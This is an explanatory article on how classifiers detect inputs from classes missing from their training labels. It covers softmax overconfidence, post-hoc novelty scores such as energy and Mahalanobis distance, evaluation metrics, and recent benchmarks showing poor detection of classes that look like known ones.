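# How classifiers detect classes missing from their training labels

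## What happens when a classifier meets a class it was never taught?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sensor readings, into a fixed list of classes. People label examples of each class, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. In use, the classifier also receives inputs from classes that aren't on the list. For example, users of a food classifier upload selfies, and a driverless car trained on city traffic encounters a kangaroo. A class is known if it has labelled examples in the training data, and new if it appears in use without having any. New class detection is the task of flagging inputs from new classes instead of assigning them to known ones.

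Classes are often missing from the training labels because of how people gather those labels. *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (Vinokurov and Weinshall, 2016) gives the example of bird tracking, where instruments record all the time but observers can label a bird's movements only by day and within sight. The data therefore include measurements but no labels for anything the birds do only at night or far away.

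### Why the answer always comes from the list

A neural network classifier computes one score for each known class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

In softmax, the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the input. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities. The output depends only on the gaps between scores, so an input with low scores for every class can get the same output as one with high scores.

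Classifiers do not spread probability evenly across classes for meaningless inputs either. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits, the top digit received an average probability of 91%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, they attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that a small lead in score becomes a large lead in probability.

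Classifiers built on explicit probability models end up in the same place through Bayes' rule. Each known class k has a prior π_k, the share of items expected to belong to it, and a density p(x | k), which is higher where the class produces more items. The probability of class k given an item x is

P(k | x) = π_k p(x | k) / [π₁ p(x | 1) + … + π_K p(x | K)]

and here too the denominator covers only the listed classes.

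Suppose two known classes, A and B, are equally common. Items from A follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and items from B follow N(4,1). The odds that an item with value x belongs to B rather than A are then exp(4x − 8).

| Item | Density under the nearer class | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2, midway between A and B | 0.054 (same for both) | 0.5 |
| x = 4, the centre of B | 0.40 | 0.9997 |
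| x = 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ |

The item at x = 10 lies six standard deviations from the mean of B, and B would produce an item at least that far out about twice in a billion draws. The classifier still assigns it to B, with a higher probability than it gives an item at the exact centre of B, because B is e³² (roughly 80 trillion) times more likely than A to produce it. The arithmetic is correct, and B would be the right answer if every item came from A or B, but that assumption is false. The evidence against it is the small denominator, about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at x = 10, which the division removes from the result.

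### New classes, outliers, shifts and ambiguous items

Many unusual inputs do not belong to a new class. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from driving. A kangaroo belongs to a class missing from urban training data, while a car with a large bullbar is an unusual member of a known class. An ordinary car may also look different under new lighting or in bad weather.

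An outlier is a single odd item, whatever the cause. It could be a sensor glitch, a rare variant, or the first specimen of something new. A class implies more items of the same kind. Vinokurov and Weinshall argue that items from missing classes are neither outliers nor anomalies, since they are ordinary members of a class that nobody labelled. But a detector that has only one such item may have no way to tell it from a glitch.

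*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates semantic shift, where the classes themselves change, from covariate shift, where only the inputs look different. Background shift is slightly broader than covariate shift and covers any change between training and use in how the known classes look or how common they are. For most purposes, a car in fog is still a car, and flagging it is a mistake. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical image classifiers that should decline any scan unlike their training scans, whatever the reason.

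An ambiguous item, such as the one at x = 2, resembles two known classes at once. Its probabilities split evenly between A and B, but each class produces items at least that far from its mean about 5% of the time, so the item is not evidence of a third class. In pattern recognition, rejecting such an item is called ambiguity reject, and rejecting an item far from every class is called distance reject. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". A rule that flags low confidence, meaning a low top probability, would flag x = 2 and pass x = 10, which is the opposite of what finding new classes requires.

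### What a detector has to work with

The phrase "unsupervised new class detection" appears in the 2019 paper on Bayesian Anomaly Detection and Classification (BADAC), a method that reserves a probability for "none of the known classes". "Unsupervised" here means only that the new class has no labelled examples. The known classes are still labelled, and many methods rely heavily on those labels. Some methods also train on a collection of unrelated outliers, which is called outlier exposure. This often helps considerably, but Yang and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on how closely those outliers resemble the ones the classifier later encounters.

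Detectors also differ in how much unlabelled data they can examine at once. A driverless car has to judge the object in front of it immediately, using only what it retained from training. A biologist with a season of tracking data can study the whole unlabelled batch together, which makes a new class easier to detect. In the two-class example, a single item at x = 10 might be a faulty reading, or a sign that class B has longer tails than the bell curve allows. Forty items bunched around x = 10 are much harder to explain either way, because random faults and long tails would tend to scatter them. Vinokurov and Weinshall consider an intermediate case, a sample of bacteria from one colony, where the biologist already knows that all the items share a class and only has to decide whether that class is a known one.

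Work on batches is called outlier detection or novelty discovery, and the two rest on rather different assumptions. In outlier detection, the odd items are few and the majority defines what is normal. In novelty discovery, unknown classes can make up most of the unlabelled set, as Yang and colleagues note.

People also want different things from a detector. Often they want it to flag individual items for a person to check. They may instead want an estimate of the new class's prevalence, its share of the data, or a description of what its members have in common. A detector that does one of these well may not do another well. For example, if a new class overlaps heavily with a known one, a batch may contain clear evidence that a tenth of the items are new but little evidence about which ones.

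### Measuring a detector

Nearly every detector computes a novelty score, a number that is higher when an input looks less like any known class, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Plain accuracy is a poor way to judge the result. If one item in a thousand is new, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore use two rates, one for each kind of item. For a score S and a threshold t,

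detection rate = P(S > t | new class)

false alarm rate = P(S > t | known class)

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the first against the second as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random new-class item scores higher than a random known-class item, with ties counting half. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Neither rate depends on prevalence, although prevalence affects the fraction of flags that are correct.

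An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so papers usually add a number measured at one fixed threshold. The most common is the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of new-class items the classifier accepts as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known items.

A simulation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for networks of linked items, shows that a classifier can be accurate on known classes and still detect new ones poorly. In one setting, the classifier labelled 98.4% of the known items correctly. But with its top class probability as the (reversed) novelty score, the AUROC for new classes was only 61%, and at the threshold that kept 95% of known items, 89% of the new ones also passed as known. A simple density model of the raw features, fitted to the known classes, reached an AUROC of about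 80%, so the features were not the cause of the poor detection.

Papers report the miss rate at 5% false alarms as FPR@95 or FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The name is misleading because many papers treat known items as the "positive" ones, so a false positive is a new-class item accepted as known, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) was an early paper to use this convention. In its headline result, the false positive rate, meaning the share of foreign images accepted as familiar, fell from 34.7% to 4.3% when 95% of the familiar images were classified correctly. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention.

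Other work reverses this convention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, treats anomalies as the positives, so its FPR at 95% is the share of clean items flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, counts unfamiliar items as positives for the AUROC, but the 95% in its FPR@95 refers to familiar items. The appendix of *GOLD* (2025), a paper on graph data, defines the measure one way and explains it the other way a few sentences later.

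The choice of positive class can change FPR@95 a great deal. Suppose the novelty scores of known items follow N(0,1), while those of new items follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.91. A threshold that passes 95% of known items misses 25% of new ones, while a threshold that catches 95% of new items flags 61% of known ones. Either figure could be reported as FPR@95. Readers can't infer the convention from the size of the figure, because a useless detector gets about 95% under both. The AUROC avoids this confusion because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

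### From antenna faults to out-of-distribution detection

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory stated the problem early and very clearly. In *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, Smyth and Mellstrom (1992) set out to design a classifier that could reject classes absent from its training. Their application was the large steerable antennas that track spacecraft. Their companion paper, *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems*, describes how they switched faulty components in and out of a working antenna in the Mojave Desert and recorded its sensors under normal conditions and under three faults. In a later field test, a neural network combined with a model of how faults persist over time classified every window of data correctly.

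Smyth and Mellstrom then left one class out of training and fed its data to two models. The network's strongest response was for "normal", even stronger than for the normal data it had trained on, so an operator would have thought the antenna was healthy. The other model, which estimated a density for each known class, gave the unfamiliar data a much lower likelihood than its training data. Smyth and Mellstrom attributed the difference to what each model learns. A discriminative model, like the network, learns only the boundaries between classes, and its behaviour far from the training data is more or less arbitrary. A generative model learns how each class produces data, so it can be used to detect an item that no known class would plausibly have produced. The test covered only one antenna and a small set of faults, and they acknowledged that choosing a cut-off would take calibration, because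 a density model fits its own training data better than new data, even from the same class.

Smyth's follow-up, *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, explained why a longer list of faults would not solve the problem. A large antenna can fail in thousands of ways, each very unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs over time is considerable. Smyth added an "all other states" class to the monitor. During a test, the new monitor flagged a two-minute stretch of data as unknown, and the sensor records later showed large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without the extra class also reacted, but reported a known fault.

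Computer vision took up the question under another name. In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave what they call its first formal definition. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from new ones. They observed that a straight boundary between dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other assigns half of all possible inputs to "dog", including a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training set. Their remedy was to penalise "open space risk", the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies far from any training example, alongside ordinary training errors. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

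openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. A system that knows six of the ten digits and meets all ten in testing faces an openness of about 13%.

Li and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, now the usual name in deep learning for flagging inputs from outside the training distribution, including inputs from new classes. Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as largely the same problem, tested in different ways. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance training on six digits and holding out four. OOD researchers tend to train on one dataset and take the unfamiliar items from another, for instance training on CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles and testing with photographs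 of house numbers. Using two datasets makes it harder to tell how well a detector picks out new classes, because the datasets also differ in style, and a detector can score well by responding to the style.

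## Do a trained classifier's confidence and features reveal a new class?

The easiest way to look for new classes is to compute a novelty score from numbers that an already trained classifier produces anyway. This requires no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call such methods post-hoc, and nearly all of them use either the network's features or its logits. The features are a long list of numbers that the network computes from an input. A final layer then combines them into one score for each known class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, which go into the softmax function.

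### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the top softmax probability, with its sign reversed so that a higher value means a less familiar input:

S_softmax = −max p_k

Suppose a network with three known classes produces the logits (5, 1, 0) for one image and (1, −3, −4) for another. The gaps between the logits are identical, so both images get a top probability of about 0.976. But the first image matches its class far more strongly than the second does. Two other scores keep that difference:

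S_maxlogit = −max z_k

S_energy = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum logit score is −5 for the first image and −1 for the second. The energy scores are −5.02 and −1.02. The second image is less familiar by both measures.

The two scores are closely related. The log of the sum equals the top logit minus log p_max, where p_max is the top softmax probability. The difference between the log of the sum and the top logit is therefore zero when the network is certain and log K when it is evenly split. This helps with ambiguous items. An image with logits (5, 5, 0) has a top probability of only 0.50, so a rule based on confidence would flag it. Its energy is −5.70, which makes it look more familiar than the image with logits (5, 1, 0). That seems right, since the image resembles two known classes.

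Both scores are based on the idea that a large logit requires features typical of some known class, and an unfamiliar input should have fewer of them. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, add that softmax can collapse informative structure in the logits. But training barely constrains the overall level of the logits, because the usual training loss, like the softmax output, depends only on the differences between them. The level is therefore more informative in some networks than in others. For new classes that resemble known ones, Shin and Kim (2026) found in *Don't Replace, Complement* that energy and softmax nearly tied on one common image network, but on another, ViT-B/16, energy had an AUROC of 62% against 74% for softmax.

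### Scores from the features

A second group of scores measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal spread of the data. Write φ(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of training items in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how features vary around their class averages, pooled over all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

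S_Maha = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where known items vary little. If the features of a class have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 16 in the second. With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the class mean. In the earlier example of classes A and B, the item at x = 10 scores 36 and the ambiguous item at x = 2 scores 4, which is the order that new class detection needs. Computing this score requires access to the training data and its labels, as Guglielmo and Masana (2026) point out in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, whereas computing energy requires neither.

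The Mahalanobis formula treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, with the same shape for every class. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested this assumption on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. If features with about a thousand dimensions were Gaussian, their lengths would barely vary within a class, because the random variations in so many directions average out. In SwinV2-B, an accurate network on which the Mahalanobis score does poorly, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether their class was known or new. Single-colour images produce short feature vectors, which explains why the score often accepted them as familiar.

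Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, a hand-cleaned set of images from outside the 1,000 known classes, this cut SwinV2-B's miss rate at 5% false alarms from 58% to 31%. It also spread the false alarms more evenly, so that they came from 728 of the known classes instead of 634. The change helped on 41 of 44 networks, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved feature lengths.

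Nearest-neighbour distance drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. It compares an input with stored training items and takes the distance to the k-th closest:

S_kNN = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍k₎)‖

where x₍k₎ is the k-th nearest training item, usually after the same normalisation. A large distance means that few known items have similar features, so the score is a rough stand-in for low density. Every direction counts equally, however, including directions where known items vary a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with class.

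Müller and Hein's averages over the 44 networks and five sets of foreign images give a sense of how the scores compare:

| Score | What it reads | Average miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | Gaps between logits | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | Largest logit | 49.0% |
| Energy | Overall level of the logits | 53.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to stored training items | 48.9% |
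| Mahalanobis | Distance to class averages, scaled by spread | 42.5% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | The same, ignoring feature length | 34.9% |

Even the best of these misses about a third of the foreign images. Some of the misses come from errors in the test data, since most of the five test sets contain some images of known classes, as Müller and Hein acknowledge. But on the hand-cleaned NINCO, normalised Mahalanobis missed between 18% and 64% of the images, depending on the network.

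### Doubt about the label and distance from the data

A low softmax probability is often a sign that the network is likely to misclassify a known item, rather than that the item belongs to a new class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) separated the known items that networks had classified correctly from those they had got wrong. Softmax confidence distinguished new items from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 68%. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance fell less, from 89% to 84%. A user who reviews the items flagged by softmax confidence will therefore see many that are familiar but hard to classify.

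Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a trained classifier's logits or features to detect new classes is fundamentally misconceived. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to separate known classes does not need to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

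In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, and in a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The Mahalanobis score uses all the directions, including those the plot leaves out, but its AUROC was only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Logit scores can't do better in such a case, because the network computes the logits from the features, so images with matching features get matching logits.

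That example is small and may have been chosen to fail, so a test on networks trained on all of ImageNet matters more. Li and colleagues took the features of four such networks and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both known and new images. A real detector never has labelled features from the new images. If even the oracle can't separate the two groups, they argue, the information isn't in the features, and they treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as error that no score computed from the features can remove. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets of new images. This measure is an estimate of the unavoidable error, not a lower bound. It could be too high, because a curved boundary might separate features that a straight one can't, or too low, because the oracle may benefit from differences in photographic style that have nothing to do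 with class.

They also found a second source of error, in which features that distinguish the new class get lost among many that don't. When they used the new images to choose which directions to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two vision transformers, the kind of network that now leads most image benchmarks, this accounted for nearly the whole gap between the score and the oracle. But the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so picking them in advance would require knowing what the new class looks like. This is the stronger of the two findings, because a better network might supply the missing features but wouldn't by itself reveal which ones the detector should use.

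Li and colleagues show that logit scores err in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug on it. Networks were much less certain about these images than about others, and logit scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. But networks were also often very confident about close-ups of striped surfaces, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and logit scores detected these no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of foreign images, softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of the foreign images when it accepted 95% of known images.

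One of their language tests is weaker evidence. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the items from a second dataset as familiar. Those items are sentences about image captions, but they use the same three labels as the training data. This is background shift, so accepting them is arguably correct when the goal is to find new classes.

### Training with outliers or an extra class

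An obvious response is outlier exposure, which adds a term for unfamiliar inputs to the training loss:

loss = (average loss on known items) + α × (average loss on outliers)

where the target for each outlier is an equal probability of 1/K for every known class, and α sets how much the outliers count. Minimising the second term pushes the network towards low confidence on anything like the outliers. Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a larger image collection. Detection improved on most of the foreign datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers.

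The training that improved detection also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On altered versions of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy images and pictures of the same objects from other collections, accuracy fell by more than 10%. Training a network to have low confidence on a wide range of inputs apparently also lowers its confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Where background shift is common, as in driving, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in detection.

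Another fix is to give the network an extra output for "other" and train it on outliers labelled "other". Li and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "other". They tested it on the remaining classes. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", presumably because they look like cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" class.

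Two outlier classes are a very small sample of everything that isn't a keyboard or a porcupine, so the experiment doesn't show how a broad collection would have done. It does illustrate why "other" is hard to learn, since the class has no common appearance and the network draws the boundary only where it has seen examples. Li and colleagues still describe an added class as the most natural way to fix the mismatch, provided that its examples represent what the system will meet. They doubt that anyone can collect such examples for applications like driving, where each surprise is different.

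### Uncertainty over the network's weights

The scores so far come from a single trained network, that is, one setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Many other settings would fit the training data about equally well. They should agree on inputs like the training data, which constrain them there, and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement might reveal a new class. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights w given the training data D and averages the predictions:

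p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The exact distribution is too complicated to compute for a network of any size. An ensemble approximates the average by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their outputs.

Researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even split. The entropy of the averaged prediction divides into two parts:

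H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

Suppose two networks both give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for classes A and B. The total entropy is 0.69, all of it in the first term. If instead one network gives 0.95 to A and the other gives 0.95 to B, the average is still an even split with an entropy of 0.69, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.20, which leaves 0.49 for disagreement. In the first case the item is ambiguous, and in the second the networks extrapolate differently. The disagreement term is called mutual information, and it measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right weights.

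This looks like the distinction that softmax confidence fails to make. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement is still about which known label fits, and that it disappears as training data accumulate. The last-layer Laplace approximation makes the reason easy to see. It holds the features fixed and treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain. It finds the best-fitting weights ŵ and approximates the distribution around them by a Gaussian whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away:

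w ~ N(ŵ, A⁻¹), with A = λI + A₁ + A₂ + … + A_n

Here λI represents the prior, the assumption about which weights are plausible before seeing any data (I is the identity matrix), and A_i is the contribution of training item i. A grows roughly in proportion to the number of training items n, so the standard deviation of the weights shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A hundred times more data makes it about ten times smaller. The uncertainty in a logit for an input with features φ depends on φᵀA⁻¹φ, which also shrinks with more data for a given φ, whether the input is a known truck or a new kind of animal.

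Li and colleagues tested this with a final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet network. As they added training data, the distribution over weights contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network. In the limit of unlimited known-class data, the disagreement vanishes, even though new classes are still just as possible. This assumes that the data constrain every relevant weight. If the training features are always zero in some direction, the corresponding part of A stays at λ however large n becomes, and predictions for inputs that activate that direction remain uncertain. But this doesn't help detect a new class whose features resemble those of a known one, such as the dogs among the cats.

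Raina and Schmah's results look like a contradiction. They compared Bayesian and ordinary networks trained on at most 5,000 images, and the Bayesian scores usually won. Their first experiments used handwritten digits as the known classes, with clothing, letters and other scripts as the foreign images. The ordinary network's score was the entropy of its softmax output, and the Bayesian score was the entropy of the average over 500 sampled networks. Averaging their results over the four foreign datasets gives the following:

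| Training images | Accuracy on digits, ordinary / Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% |
| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% |

The Bayesian advantage shrinks from 39 points to 16 as the training set grows, which Li and colleagues' argument would predict. With 500 images, part of the advantage may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier. With 5,000, the two networks are almost equally accurate and a large gap remains, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The Bayesian network's AUROC rises with more data, whereas Li and colleagues saw it fall. A likely reason is that Raina and Schmah trained whole networks, so extra data also improved the features, while Li and colleagues kept the features fixed.

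On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, the advantage nearly disappeared. Average AUROC rose from 90.5% to 91.2% for entropy and from 90.7% to 92.6% for the maximum logit, and fell slightly for nearest-neighbour distance in the logits. Mutual information, the term that isolates disagreement between networks, reached only 68.7%. Raina and Schmah attribute this to their choice of prior, but it still fits poorly with the theory that disagreement signals unfamiliarity. Averaging over weights seems worthwhile when labelled data are scarce, but perhaps more because it steadies the predictions than because the disagreement picks out new classes.

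### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

The main argument for using a trained classifier's scores to detect new classes is that detection improves as the classifier does. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained networks on some classes of standard image datasets and tested them on the rest. Across datasets and three detection methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting new ones. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the datasets, because digits are easier than photographs for both tasks. But the pattern also held on ImageNet, where they picked 1,000 new classes that resembled the known ones and another 1,000 that did not. Across a range of network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

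They applied this finding by improving an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with values slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. With its maximum logit as the score, the classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six standard benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same training improvements, its advantage over the plain classifier was negligible. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition had come from comparing new methods with poorly trained baselines.

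Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among items to which it gives a top probability of 0.8, it is right 80% of the time. The usual training loss rewards calibration, so a more accurate network should also have more reliable confidence, and low confidence should then be a better sign of a new class. The last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns only items from the known classes. The Bayes classifier for classes A and B is perfectly calibrated on such items, yet it gives B a probability of almost exactly 1 for an item at x = 10. A more plausible explanation is that accurate networks learn more detailed features, some of which also happen to distinguish new classes.

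The correlation between accuracy and detection also has a limit, so the most accurate network available is not necessarily the best at detecting new classes. Krumpl and colleagues trained 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, varying only the training procedure, and tested each with 21 detectors on eight foreign datasets. Among versions less accurate than the standard one, which scored 76%, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate versions, it declined very slightly (−0.08). Some of the procedures that raise accuracy most, such as training on blends of two images, squeeze the features into a smaller region, where known and new items overlap more. The choice of detector also mattered a great deal, and several of the best detectors performed at or near their peak on the standard version, which researchers had probably used to develop them.

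Later open-set work tries to arrange the features so that each known class forms a tight cluster, well separated from the others, leaving the space in between for unknowns. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts label smoothing for each training image according to how clearly the image already stands out from competing classes, and reports gains of up to 4.7% on Vaze and colleagues' benchmark. Tight clusters follow Scheirer and colleagues' idea of limiting how far a known label extends into empty space. However, the features of a new class, such as dogs, could still fall inside the cluster of a known class, such as cats.

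### Broad pre-training and replies to Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues concede that training first on a large and varied collection of images usually helps, because a network that has to separate many things learns more features. In their tests using softmax confidence, a small network trained only on ImageNet missed 83% of images from new classes, while DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, missed 56%. But even with DINOv2's features, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest new classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the ordinary scores did considerably worse.

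Some of the gains from pre-training arise because the network has already learned the supposedly new classes from labelled pictures. Several of the best networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes later treated as new. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped for these networks while accuracy hardly changed, and Vaze and colleagues noticed the same problem with a vision transformer in their tests.

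A faulty benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. Memos, the supposedly new class, were still in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. He presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' critique, because a faulty benchmark can be fixed, unlike a mismatch between what the score measures and the question being asked.

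His results on correctly built tests largely agree with theirs. He switched off parts of a network, recorded how its internal representation of an input shifted, and tried to use those shifts to detect new classes. In 19 settings covering documents, text and images, a classifier with labelled examples of both known and new items reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to known items matched it. The hardest case was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the classifier with labels reached 0.88 and every detector without them scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

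Shin and Kim's work bears on the critique's point about irrelevant features, although they don't present it as a reply. For each known class, they find the 16 feature directions that its members activate most, and measure how unusual an input is along those directions alone. They add this measure to an existing score, using only known-class data. This raised the AUROC for new classes similar to known ones in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. So known-class data do contain some guidance about which features to use, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues. Weak scores improved most. On ViT-B/16, the AUROC rose from 73.5% to 78.1% for softmax confidence, but only from 79.9% to 81.1% for normalised Mahalanobis.

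## How well do current image classifiers detect new classes, and does naming candidates help?

Current image classifiers are good at detecting new classes that look nothing like the known ones, but poor at detecting those that resemble a known class. The clearest evidence of this weakness comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found photographs of new classes in ImageNet's validation set and tested classifiers on them.

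### New classes hidden in ImageNet

Researchers test classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes on its validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. The annotators gave 2,597 photographs none of the 1,000 labels, mostly because they were uncertain, and Rozumnyi and colleagues used these as candidate photographs of new classes. A photograph of a new class that passed ImageNet's original human checks is likely to look a lot like a known class. It was also collected in the same way as the known images, so differences in style give a detector little help.

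Two annotators independently judged each candidate image using its original label, reverse image search results, and a description from GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images. They also had two lists of known classes to rule out, one from a model's similarity ranking and one from confusions in the earlier relabelling. They counted an image as new only if its object had a specific name outside the 1,000 classes and no object from those classes appeared anywhere in the image. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they set the image aside unless all three came to agree.

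This left 655 images from 522 new classes. Another 962 candidates contained a known object, and 980 stayed ambiguous. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the candidates as showing no known class, but 197 of those did contain one. More than half of the 655 images show close relatives of the labelled class, such as a tayra (a weasel-like animal) labelled as a weasel, or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Other labels are further off, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

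Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors, including softmax confidence, energy, nearest-neighbour distance and several versions of the Mahalanobis distance. DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, had the lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms, 64.4%, using a variant of the normalised Mahalanobis score. The lowest rate for ResNet50, a much smaller and older network, was 80.2%. They then tried 22 more classifiers, and none got below 64.4%.

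The most accurate of the eight classifiers, EVA02-L, does far better on other test sets:

| Test set | Images | EVA02-L's lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO (hand-checked classes) | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD (hand-checked classes) | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

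These figures all slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 detectors for each test set after seeing the results. The 65.0% comes from only 655 images, so its margin of error is just under 4 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

However, the set contains only images that people had mistaken for known classes, so the 65% miss rate applies to lookalikes. In ordinary use, a classifier would also receive easier cases. The training photographs also came through ImageNet's collection process and probably contain similar mistakes. A network trained on some tayras mislabelled as "weasel", for example, may be more likely to classify another tayra as a weasel.

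### Near and far classes

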